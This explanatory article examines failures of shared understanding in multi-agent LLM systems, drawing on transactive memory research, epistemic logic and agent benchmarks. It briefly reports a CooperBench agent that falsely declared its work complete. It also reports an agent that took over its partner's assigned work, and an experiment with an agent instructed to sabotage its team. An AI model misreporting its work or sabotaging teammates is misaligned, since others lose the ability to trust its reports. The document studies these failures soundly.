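# Failures of shared understanding among cooperating language model agents

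## What cooperating agents can and cannot know about each other

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and continues until it judges the job finished. Developers often put several agents on one job, to search many sources at once or to write different parts of a program. These agents share a goal, but each can be wrong about what a teammate has found out, what it is working on, or whether it tested the work it handed over. Psychologists and organisation researchers have developed concepts for the same problems in human teams, mainly transactive memory (the knowledge divided among a group's members, together with their beliefs about who knows what), shared mental models (similar expectations about the task and the team) and common ground (what each party to a conversation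 believes the others have understood).

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that splits a user's question into parts and assigns them to subagents, which search in parallel. At first, the engineers let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each search was a reasonable response to a vague instruction, and no subagent could see how the others had interpreted theirs. The engineers responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its share of the work.

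### What an agent has to go on

The model inside an agent does not change while it works. Training gave it a great deal of general knowledge, such as what a semiconductor is or how to write Python, but nothing about its current job. It knows about the job only from its context, the text it can read at a given moment. The user's request is only a small part of that text. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), much of the rest comes from standing instructions, project files, stored memories and guides to particular kinds of work. The harness, the software around the model, puts these together. As the agent works, the context grows to include its own messages and the results of its searches and commands.

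Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two ways an agent can lose information it has already read. Models recall the contents of a context less accurately as it grows longer, which engineers call context rot. And when the context nears its maximum length, the harness may have the model summarise it and start a new context from the summary. If the summary leaves out too much, the agent loses details whose importance becomes clear only later. So even a single agent has a kind of handoff problem when it passes information to its later self.

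Two copies of the same model therefore know different things about a job as soon as their contexts differ, and in most systems they differ from the start. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, when one agent starts another in the company's current software, the new agent receives its own standing instructions, a written task from the first agent, the descriptions of its tools and usually the project's instruction file. It does not receive the first agent's conversation or search results. If the first agent has spent an hour finding out which of two databases is out of date, the second learns of it only if the first includes it in the task description. The exception is a fork, which begins with a copy of the whole conversation so far. But a fork's later steps also stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the first agent.

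### Three arrangements, and what each one loses

How much an agent can learn about its teammates depends on who may write to whom. Anthropic's research system uses an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job, instructs other agents and collects their results. Anthropic argues that parallel workers suit broad questions that would overfill one context. As the semiconductor example shows, information is lost on the way down because the orchestrator has read the user's question but the workers have read only the orchestrator's instructions. More is lost on the way up, since by Anthropic's figures a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word pieces that models process) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The orchestrator cannot tell from such a summary whether a missing source was never found, was found but seemed irrelevant, or was cut for brevity.

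In the 2025 system, the workers exchanged no information with each other, and the orchestrator could not redirect them once they had started. These restrictions have since loosened. In Anthropic's current software, a subagent with the messaging tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session, so it knows whom it can write to. The list does not include what each agent has found out.

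In a pipeline, each agent passes finished work to the next, and every handoff (the passing of work or information from one agent to another) loses something. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented manufacturer. Its forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books lorries and warehouses. The forecasting agent passes on only the number, without the chart or any record of how it arrived at the figure. The planning agent is in an even worse position than the purchasing agent, because it receives both the forecast and confirmation that materials are on their way. These look like two pieces of evidence, but the materials were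 ordered because of the forecast.

Words can also change meaning as they pass between agents. In another example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to resume normal use, which overloads the substation. Both examples illustrate how such failures can happen but not how often they do, and Reid and colleagues concede that there is little data on failures in real deployments.

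In the remaining arrangement, peers work side by side and exchange messages with nobody in charge. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents this way. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program, and could read only that feature's description. The agents could message each other at any time, and the harness put each message into the recipient's context at its next step. Afterwards the researchers merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. An agent in this set-up sees only what its partner says about its code, not the code itself, so anything the partner omits or misreports stays hidden until the merge.

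Some harnesses give peers more shared information. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a guide to an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, describes teammates that share a task list, with each task marked as pending, in progress or completed. A file lock stops two agents from claiming the same task at once, which removes one cause of duplicated work. Each agent also has a mailbox file for messages. The software reports a message as sent once it has written it to the recipient's mailbox, so the sender can't tell from that report whether the recipient has read or understood the message.

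Real systems mix these forms. Anthropic's research system, for example, ends with a short pipeline in which a separate agent receives the search findings and matches the claims to their sources.

### Who knows, who is doing, who has checked

An agent can be wrong about what a teammate knows. For example, the instruction to research the semiconductor shortage makes sense only to a reader who already knows which shortage the user meant and which aspect of it matters. The lead agent had the user's question in its context and wrote as if the subagents had it too.

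An agent can also be wrong about what a teammate is doing. In one *CooperBench* run, an agent announced that it would edit a certain file and call a function that its partner was writing, and the partner announced where it would insert the related code. The merge still failed because the first agent proceeded as if its partner's code would not exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces another exchange from the same experiments. One agent warned that there would be a conflict if its partner added both the section header and the first agent's portion of the code. The partner had this warning in its context, but it replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's portion, and took over work that its teammate was doing.

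Mistakes about who has checked something are harder for agents to notice during a run. Another agent in *CooperBench* promised to add a particular test at the top of a function, at lines 100 to 104, and later reported the work complete with a tick mark. After the merge, the code was not there. The partner had believed the report and built on it. It knew who was doing the job but wrongly believed that someone had made sure it was done. It could not have looked for itself because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues point out that the first agent's messages included no code that would have let the partner check.

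A harness can cause the same mistake. In Anthropic's agent teams, a teammate that has to plan before it acts sends its plan to the lead agent for approval. The software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so the teammate would be wrong to take the approval as a sign that the lead had read the plan.

### Distributed, mutual and common knowledge

Logicians and computer scientists have precise terms for what a group knows. Halpern and Moses (1990) give the standard definitions for computer systems in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact follows from everything its members know, taken together. For example, if one subagent knows that a factory has closed, and another knows that a certain carmaker buys its chips only from that factory, the pair has distributed knowledge that the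 carmaker has lost its supply, although neither subagent knows it. A fact is mutual knowledge if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if every member knows it, every member knows that every member knows it, and so on without end. All common knowledge is therefore mutual knowledge, and all mutual knowledge is distributed knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact goes from mutual to common knowledge.

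People, or agents, sometimes act on higher levels of knowledge, such as what one knows about what another knows. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses analyse, two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both therefore know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice does not know that Bob knows this, because her own forehead might be clean, in which case he would see no mud. Their father then says aloud that at least one child is muddy, and repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice concludes from Bob's no that he sees mud on her, since otherwise he would have known at once that he was the muddy one. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer yes the second time. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because each would still not have known that the other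 knew.

When an orchestrator writes the same fact into each worker's instructions, every worker knows the fact, but none knows that the others know it unless the orchestrator also tells them that everyone has received it.

When agents communicate by message, each further level of knowledge about what the other knows requires another message. Suppose two coding agents, A and B, exchange messages that may fail to arrive. A has decided to write one section of the program and wants B to leave it alone.

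| Step | What A knows | What B knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any message | A will write the section | Nothing about the section |
| A's message reaches B | As before; A cannot tell whether the message arrived | A will write the section |
| B's acknowledgement reaches A | B knows that A will write the section | As before; B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived |
| A's reply to the acknowledgement reaches B | As before; A cannot tell whether the reply arrived | A knows that B knows that A will write the section |

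The plan is mutual knowledge from the second row on. Each further message that arrives adds at most one level, and whoever sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two generals who will win only if they attack together and who must communicate through a messenger the enemy might capture. No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose that some number were enough. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it did not. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and one fewer would have been enough. The same reasoning removes every earlier message, but with no messages the second general would never have heard of the plan.

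Agents that write code or search the web seldom have to act at the same instant, so they can usually do with less than common knowledge. The kind of knowledge in the third row of the table is probably enough for a division of labour. Halpern and Moses define weaker versions of common knowledge for actions that have to happen eventually or within a set time, and *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) offers a notion of common knowledge for changing situations in which the traditional kind does not arise.

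Halpern and Moses note that when processors share one memory and their knowledge rests on its contents, all levels of group knowledge, up to common knowledge, collapse into one. Shared files do not give language model agents this kind of memory, because an agent knows only what it has read into its own context. An agent that updates a shared task list cannot conclude that its teammates have looked at it since. The project instruction file comes closer to shared memory because the harness loads it into each subagent's context at the start, although in Anthropic's software a developer can switch that off for a particular subagent.

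Halpern and Moses assume that a processor knows everything that follows from the information it has, but a language model can have a teammate's plan in its context and act as if it had never seen it, as the agent that ignored its partner's code did. Khatua and colleagues read fifty failed runs by hand and attributed 42 percent of them to this kind of failure. The levels are therefore best treated as an upper limit on what an agent could know from its messages. The theory also counts only true things as knowledge, so the partner that relied on the missing test merely believed that the test was there.

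### Human teams as a guide

Research on human teams is likely to help here, because people and agents both have separate stores of information, coordinate largely in ordinary language, and have to guess at what they cannot see. Reid and colleagues observe that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, and think that some management practices, such as clear roles and well-designed communication channels, may carry over. They also warn that intuitions about people can mislead. Someone who excels at physics is probably competent at mathematics, and colleagues rely on such regularities when they decide whom to ask or trust, but a model may write expert code and then misread a simple chart. Agents built on the same model may also share its blind spots, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds. Agents have some advantages too.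 With a fork, a harness can give one agent roughly everything another has read and said, which no manager can do for employees. A concept from human teams might therefore require abilities that agents lack, or describe a problem that a harness can remove by copying text.

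## Transactive memory: how human groups keep track of who knows what

In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed that people in close relationships use each other as memory aids. For example, someone may not know where the candles are but can find them in a blackout by asking their partner. Wegner called this transactive memory and expanded the theory in 1987. Organisation researchers later applied it to work groups, from anaesthesia teams to software developers, and call the arrangement a group's transactive memory system.

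### The store and the directory

Suppose one partner in a couple agrees to handle the household's bills. The other now thinks of that partner as the one who knows about money. Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, calls this directory updating. When a letter arrives from the bank, the second partner passes it on without trying to remember its contents. This is information allocation, in which new information goes to the member responsible for its subject. A year later, the second partner wants to know the interest rate on the mortgage and asks the first. Wegner calls this retrieval coordination, which means using what one knows about the other members to decide where to look.

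The second partner never learned the interest rate but knew whom to ask. That belief about whom to ask is an entry in a directory, the part of the system that records which member knows or handles which subject. The store and the directory can fail separately. A member may hold a fact that nobody knows to ask about, or an entry may point to someone who has forgotten the answer. Each member has a private directory, and these directories may disagree.

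*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) explains the directory by analogy with computers. Computers that share one memory can read from it, but those with separate memories each need an abbreviated record of what the others contain. People need the same kind of record because their brains have no direct connection, and so do agents with separate contexts.

People start filling in their directories of who knows what with stereotypes when they meet a stranger, such as guesses based on age or sex. Wegner and colleagues describe three better sources. Partners may agree on who will be responsible for a subject. They may notice which of them knows more about it, sometimes from slight hints, as when someone who likes the zoo turns out to know about animals. Or they may know who had access to the information, such as who took the phone call about the party, or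 who talked to the host longest or most recently.

Researchers often reduce transactive memory to "a shared understanding of who knows what". Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, object that this leaves out too much. If three colleagues have read the same report, and each knows the others have read it, they know exactly who knows what, but this is useless because nobody can tell the others anything new. The members must also know different things, and they must use their understanding of who knows what to decide who stores new information and whom to ask for it. Over time these parts strengthen each other. For example, once colleagues send every tax question to one person, she learns more tax law, the others stop keeping up, and everyone becomes surer of whom to ask.

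### Couples and strangers

Wegner, Erber and Raymond tested the theory on 59 student couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences on cards, such as "Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur", and tried to remember one underlined item in each. The items came from seven categories, including science, food, alcohol and television. The two people sat together but could not discuss the cards. The experimenters told some pairs which member was the "expert" in each category, and gave the other pairs no such assignments. After a five-minute jigsaw puzzle, each person wrote down alone everything they could remember. A pair's score was the number of items that at least one member recalled.

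| Average items recalled per pair | No categories assigned | Categories assigned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

(A later sentence in the paper gives 25.43 and 30.78 for the strangers. The figures in the table fit its other averages better.)

Couples did better than strangers when the experimenters left them alone, but much worse when the experimenters assigned subjects to each partner. Wegner and colleagues conclude that the assignment disrupted an unspoken division of subjects that the couples already had. On a questionnaire, partners agreed about which of them knew more in an average of 5.52 of the seven categories, compared with 4.04 for pairs of strangers and 3.5 by chance. The assignment did not affect how well couples did the jigsaw puzzle, so it probably did not just distract or annoy them.

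The evidence that couples divided the list is weaker. Their advantage over strangers was only just significant, on a one-tailed test, and Wegner and colleagues call it not particularly robust. The reported averages also imply that the items partners recalled overlapped more in couples (about 6.4 items) than in pairs of strangers (5.0), whereas dividing the list should have reduced the overlap. Each person remembered more when sitting beside their own partner than beside a stranger (18.90 items against 16.31). Because everyone took the memory test alone, the experiment did not test retrieval, the step in which one partner asks the other.

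Under the assignment, couples fell clearly behind strangers only on items that lay in their own field and that the experimenter had also assigned to them, so that the assignment matched their usual division of labour. They recalled 17 percent of these items, and strangers 28 percent. One would expect couples to have more trouble with items that they normally left to their partner and now had to remember themselves. Wegner and colleagues had not predicted this result, and the analysis covered only 21 pairs. They suggest that an explicit instruction may make people unsure or overconfident about a job they used to do without thinking, or may disrupt it, as a tennis stroke falters when the player analyses it.

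In *Transactive Memory in Small, Intimate Groups*, Barnier, Klein and Harris (2018) list two main challenges for the theory. One is deciding whether to study the individual or the group, and the other is showing that a pair remembers more than its two members would separately. In many cognitive psychology experiments, other people's influence instead disrupts what each person recalls. *We Remember, We Forget* (2011), a study of older couples, attributes part of this conflict with the theory to the fact that most of those experiments used strangers and fairly meaningless material.

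### Groups that learned a task together

Work groups provide better evidence, because researchers can decide who gets to know whom. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, first recalling the procedure and then building a radio. Those who had trained in a group stayed in it, while the others joined new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers concluded from videotapes of the groups at work that the benefit came mainly from transactive memory.

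In a follow-up published in 1996, Moreland, Argote and Krishnan tested whether these groups did better because their members already knew and liked each other. They gave some of the people who had trained alone a team-building exercise with their future group, but those groups still did worse than groups that had learned the task together.

The most interesting experiment for agents is Moreland and Myaskovsky's (2000), which gave group members a ranking of one another's skills at the different parts of the job without letting them train together or talk beforehand. The ranking improved both the groups' transactive memory and their performance, so members can apparently learn who knows what from a written list. *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, a review of 64 studies by Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues (2021), supports this. It found that such systems usually form through communication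 about expertise, but can form without direct communication between members. It also found that groups with a well-developed system do not always share information well.

### When a member leaves

Replacing a member should hurt a group that depends on knowing who knows what. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, tested this with laboratory groups that had developed a transactive memory system on an assembly task and then had one member replaced. According to Lewis and Herndon's summary, the groups tended to keep using their old division of knowledge, which no longer matched their members, and their performance suffered. Groups that the researchers coached to pause and reflect on what their members knew avoided this problem and even did better than groups whose membership had stayed the same, perhaps because they used what the newcomer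 brought.

Lewis and colleagues traced the poor performance to errors in how members stored and retrieved information, not to gaps in the directory of who knows what. So correcting the directory may not be enough if members keep sending information to the wrong place out of habit.

The damage may also depend on who talks to whom. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* proposes that a group in which everyone can talk to everyone has more direct paths for information, while a group that communicates through one central member has a clearer rule for who coordinates. An orchestrator and its workers form a centralised group.

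### What the standard questionnaire measures

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom test what each employee knows and whom each would ask, so many use a questionnaire that Kyle Lewis, an organisation researcher, published in 2003. It covers three signs of transactive memory that Liang and colleagues had looked for in their videotapes: members know different things (specialisation), rely on one another's knowledge (credibility), and combine that knowledge smoothly (coordination).

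Lewis and Herndon explain that these are symptoms of a transactive memory system, not parts of it. Researchers infer the system when all three signs appear together, on the assumption that it produces them. One sign alone is not evidence, since a group may score high on coordination because it follows a detailed schedule or has a formal hierarchy. The questionnaire also doesn't record anyone storing a fact or asking for one. Nor does it record each person's actual directory, so it can't show whether the entries are correct, and colleagues who are confidently wrong about who knows what could in principle score well.

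This makes the scale a poor instrument for agent teams. A developer can give each agent a different role and fix the order of the work, and models may accept whatever their teammates write. Such a team would show specialisation, coordination and credibility even if no agent had learned anything about another, which would contradict the assumption that only a transactive memory system produces all three together. A better test would be to ask each agent who holds a given fact and compare its answer with what is in the other agents' contexts. Lewis and Herndon likewise recommend direct measures for studying how a transactive memory system develops or functions.

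### The link with team performance

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined the results of 65 studies. They had to sort through more than 50 terms that the field had used for what teams know, according to a later replication by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017). Measures of transactive memory and similar kinds of divided knowledge correlated with team performance at 0.44 after a correction for unreliable measurement (0.37 without it), based on 26 correlations from 1,510 groups. The corrected figure corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in performance between teams.

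| Measure or type of team | Correlation with team performance |
| --- | --- |
| Whole transactive memory system | 0.47 |
| Specialisation only | 0.35 |
| Performance measured objectively | 0.42 |
| Performance judged by raters | 0.50 |
| Project teams | 0.54 |
| Action teams | 0.47 |
| Decision-making teams | 0.30 |

The lower figure for specialisation fits Lewis and Herndon's argument that divided knowledge is useful only with the rest of the system, although the two estimates' margins of error overlap.

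Correlations like these do not show that transactive memory causes success, since success may itself lead team members to trust one another. The way researchers collected the data may also explain some of the correlation. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that divided knowledge correlated with good teamwork behaviour (planning, coordinating, helping) at 0.78 in non-experimental studies but only 0.49 in experiments. The radio experiments are therefore better evidence of a causal effect than the more numerous questionnaire studies.

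Chou, Lin and Chou followed 98 undergraduates working in teams on strategic decisions and found no significant relation between transactive memory and performance. With so few teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the result also fits the low figure for decision-making teams in the table. Lewis and Herndon offer predictions for others to test. They expect transactive memory to help most when a group can divide the task into parts, shares one goal and can show whether an answer is correct. They also expect it to help more with carrying out work than with choosing or generating ideas. Programming by several agents would meet all of these conditions.

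### How a directory fails

Wegner and colleagues describe one breakdown, in which one partner in a couple has always remembered directions and the other may start to do so. Until they agree on who is responsible, each may leave a route for the other to remember, and they get lost. The theory also implies other failures. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, propose that systems vary in accuracy (whether members are right about one another's expertise), sharedness (whether they all have the same picture) and validation (whether members play their part in the system). A group can be good at one of these and bad at another.

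Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are organising a conference. The table lists four facts, who knows each one, and whom each organiser would ask about it.

| Fact | Who holds it | Ana would ask | Ben would ask | Chloe would ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hall may hold at most 180 people | Ana | (knows it) | Nobody | Ana |
| The main speaker uses a wheelchair | Ben | Chloe | (knows it) | Nobody |
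| The caterer needs final numbers by Thursday | Chloe | Ben | Chloe | (knows it) |
| The hotel allows free cancellation until the 10th | Nobody | Ben | Ana | Nobody |

Ben prints the tickets. His directory has no entry for the hall's limit, so it doesn't occur to him that a colleague might know of one, and he prints 220. Chloe could have sent him to Ana, but he had no more reason to ask Chloe than anyone else.

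Ana is wrong about who knows the speaker's needs. Chloe looks after the speakers, so Ana asks her, and Chloe truthfully answers that she hasn't heard of any special needs. Ana concludes that the stage doesn't need a ramp, but the speaker had phoned Ben to ask for one.

Ana's entry for the caterer still points to Ben, but Chloe took over the catering from him last week. If Ana asks Ben about the deadline, he may send her to Chloe, but if he is in a hurry he may give her the Friday deadline he remembers, which the caterer has since moved. An outdated entry can do more harm than one that was never right, because the person it points to used to know the answer and may still give the old one with confidence.

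The hotel emailed its cancellation date to both Ana and Ben. Each deleted the message, believing the other would keep it. The group still has distributed knowledge of the first three facts, but it has lost the fourth. Better directories would not help at this point, because the mistake happened when the information arrived. Ana and Ben will not notice the mistake until one of them asks the other for the date.

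A group can fail even when the entry is correct. Chloe asks Ana about the hall, and Ana tells her that the limit is 180. But Chloe has seen 250 chairs in the room, decides that Ana must be mistaken, and orders lunch for 250. She knew who the expert was but did not believe her. (Agent teams can have this trouble too, even when they know who the expert is.)

People who are wrong about who knows what often find out as soon as they ask, because the other person says "I don't know, try Ben". Language models may be less likely to admit that they don't know. In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly use generative AI at work, one of whom complained that it always acts as if it knows everything. If an agent answers a misdirected question with a plausible guess, the agent that asked has no sign that it went to the wrong teammate.

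### What a newly started agent team lacks

The theory assumes that members stay together long enough to learn about each other. The couples in the 1991 experiment had known each other for over two years on average, although one joint training session was enough for the radio groups. A team of agents often has no shared past, and if the harness starts a different agent for the next job, what the others knew about the previous one is out of date.

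Group members must also learn from experience whom to ask. When a colleague gives a bad answer about tax, people remember and ask someone else next time. An agent retains what it learns about a teammate only while that information stays in its context or in a file it will read again. From interviews about people working with AI tools, not teams of agents, Meske and colleagues concluded that generative AI recognises a user's expertise only temporarily and lacks metamemory, the knowledge of what oneself and others know. Memory systems for agents can supply some of what is missing, but only if they record facts about teammates as well as the task.

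Real specialisation is the condition that agent teams most easily appear to meet. Three copies of one model have the same general knowledge, whatever their instructions call them. If a developer names one of them "security expert" but gives it no extra documents or tools, the title adds an entry to its teammates' directory of who knows what, but the agent knows no more about security than they do. The title is like the stereotypes people first use to guess what a stranger knows, except that the agents may never replace it with anything better. Agents built on different models, or with access to different data, can be real specialists.

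Copies of one model differ only in their contexts, so a directory for them should record what each copy has read or done. This corresponds to access, which Wegner and colleagues list as a source of directory entries. A harness can log this more exactly than a person could remember it, but the log would not show what an agent has since lost to context rot or summarization.

A team can do without some of these conditions. Lewis and Herndon cite research on groups formed in response to emergencies, which had changing members and unstable goals but coordinated well without the usual features of a transactive memory system. The skill rankings that Moreland and Myaskovsky handed out also replaced some of the experience members would otherwise have needed, probably in part because they described people's actual skills. In the 1991 experiment, the experimenters assigned strangers areas of expertise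 without regard to what they knew, and the strangers gained only about 2.5 items, which was not statistically significant. An orchestrator that hands out titles is doing what those experimenters did. Telling each worker what the others have already read is closer to handing out the skill rankings.

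## Recognising the expert and using what the expert knows

Suppose one of four agents has read the manual for a database and the others have not. The team benefits only if that agent realises it knows more than its teammates, they recognise this too, and they then prefer its answer to their own. The theory of transactive memory tends not to distinguish these steps, perhaps because couples and work groups learn them together. (Credibility, one of the three signs in Lewis's questionnaire, mainly concerns the last step.) With agents, researchers can separate the steps, for example by telling the whole team which agent is the expert and seeing whether any of the others follow it.

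### Teams that knew who the expert was

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of four agents that had no assigned roles. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, with the whole conversation in every agent's context. A majority vote on their final answers decided the team's answer.

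Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The team's error is how far each item is from its place in an expert ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard, added up over all 15 items. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the facts that everyone has point to the wrong one. The agents ran on two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the official reasoning about the items, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. Some teams had to work out who was well informed. Others got a prompt that named the expert and told everyone to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for specific reasons, and avoid averaging.

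| Average ranking error (lower is better) | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the survival tasks and helped somewhat with the election. The last column comes from a smaller experiment in which all four agents had the expert's information. Those teams did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion doesn't by itself make a good answer worse, and the loss appears when only one of the four agents has the expert's information.

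Agents did better on the moon task with a more forceful prompt, which Pappu and colleagues produced using an automatic optimiser. It instructed agents to copy the expert exactly unless a proposed change met a long list of conditions. The error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. So these agents could defer to the expert, but only under an instruction that made discussion nearly pointless.

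### What the figure of 41 percent measures

In a separate experiment, teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The teams fell short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 percent, which is the paper's best-known result.

| Percentage of answers correct | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
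| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28 and its "best member" scored 47.5, a shortfall of 41.1 percent. This figure comes from teams that did not know who the expert was, although the abstract attributes it to teams that did. The "best member" here is whichever model got each question right, so it changes from question to question. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which no discussion could reliably pick out. The unaided teams scored within two points of their best single model on four of the five tests, a difference too small to mean much on 100 questions. A team did much worse than its best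 model only on the maths questions, where that model's two teammates got little more than a third of the answers right.

When the researchers told the teams which model was the expert, the teams beat their best single model on four tests. The researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which model had answered it correctly, which is help that no real team gets. A team that copied the named agent's answers would have matched the scores in the last column.

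This lets us separate two losses. The improvement from naming the expert measures the team's loss from not knowing whom to follow, and the remaining gap to the last column measures its loss from not following the expert. These losses were, respectively, 8 and 11.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 12 and 4 on the maths questions, and 9 and 2.3 on SimpleQA. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is using expertise, not identifying it. Their survival tasks support this, but on the five tests identifying the expert mattered at least as much.

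### Meeting in the middle

In one discussion of the moon task, the non-experts wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list. The expert refused, saying that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that spacesuits regulate temperature. A teammate acknowledged these points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

Pappu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to count how often non-experts proposed compromises or deferred to the expert, and how often the expert gave way, in conversations where everyone knew who the expert was. The more often non-experts proposed compromises, the further the team fell short of the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the election task. Teams also did worse when the expert gave way more often (0.58 and 0.61) and better when non-experts deferred more often. The correlations on the yacht task were in the same direction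 but not significant. Correlations can't establish that compromise caused the errors, though it is a natural explanation when the answer is a ranking. A multiple-choice question has no middle position, which may be why naming the expert helped more on most of the standard tests.

The researchers suspect that models compromise because their training rewards agreeableness, but they did not compare them with models that lack this training.

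Larger teams fell further behind their expert. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and found that team size correlated with the shortfall, with coefficients from 0.32 to 0.59. But every added member was a non-expert, so the expert's share of the vote fell from a half to an eighth. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the number of experts grew with the team.

Averaging may also protect a team from bad information. In a further experiment on the survival tasks, one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, while nobody else had special information. The teams' results hardly suffered, although there were only three runs per condition. Pappu and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces a saboteur's influence just as it reduces an expert's. The same would apply to an honest agent with an outdated manual. They did not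 test teams that were told the saboteur was the expert, which would have shown how much deference harms a team when it defers to the wrong agent.

### Is the contrast with human teams fair?

Pappu and colleagues say that human teams, unlike agent teams, reliably match their expert once they know who it is. They ran no human groups and rely on older studies, chiefly Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) and two papers by Yetton and Bottger (1982 and 1983). They also cite research by Meslec and colleagues (2014) on groups that do not know who their expert is. Such groups usually beat their average member but not their best one. The agent teams did the same, so if they differ from human teams, it is only when the team knows who its expert is.

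Matching the expert agent in the survival tasks is harder than matching the best member of an ordinary group. The best member of an ordinary group does better than the others but still makes mistakes that colleagues can correct. The expert agent had the official reasoning, so its teammates had little to add. Pappu and colleagues also note that human groups match their best member when that member can demonstrate that an answer is right. This is possible when the answer has a proof, but hardly possible for the claim that a heating unit belongs near the bottom of a list.

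The contrast with human groups is not fair on the five standard tests. Teams with a named expert matched or beat their best single model, which is the usual standard for human groups, on every test except MMLU Pro, where they fell half a point short. The contrast is more convincing on the survival tasks, where agents explicitly told to follow the expert still did much worse than the expert. Moreland and Myaskovsky's radio groups, by comparison, improved when they received a ranking of one another's skills. But a fair test would give one person in four the official reasoning and use the same voting rule. The result for agents also might not hold for models newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

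### Working out what each teammate needs

An orchestrator often has the opposite problem. It knows the most about the job and has to judge what each worker lacks, as in Anthropic's semiconductor example. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 110 scenarios, each with two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. In one, a theorist and a coder work on the same optimisation problem, each has a reviewer, and a dispatcher alternates between the two pairs. Only the reviewers should get the rule for scoring work, but all four workers need to know what to report at the end of a turn. Every scenario also contains a distractor, such as advice on writing prompts, which may help the orchestrator but is no use to any worker.

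The model under test answers each scenario in two ways, by listing the pieces each role should get and by writing the actual instructions for each role. An answer passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. A program marks the written instructions by looking for the words and phrases that distinguish each piece from the others. A required piece counts as present if at least 70 percent of its distinguishing words and phrases appear, and a piece the role should not get counts as leaked if at least 30 percent do. The program agreed with human markers in 712 of 716 cases.

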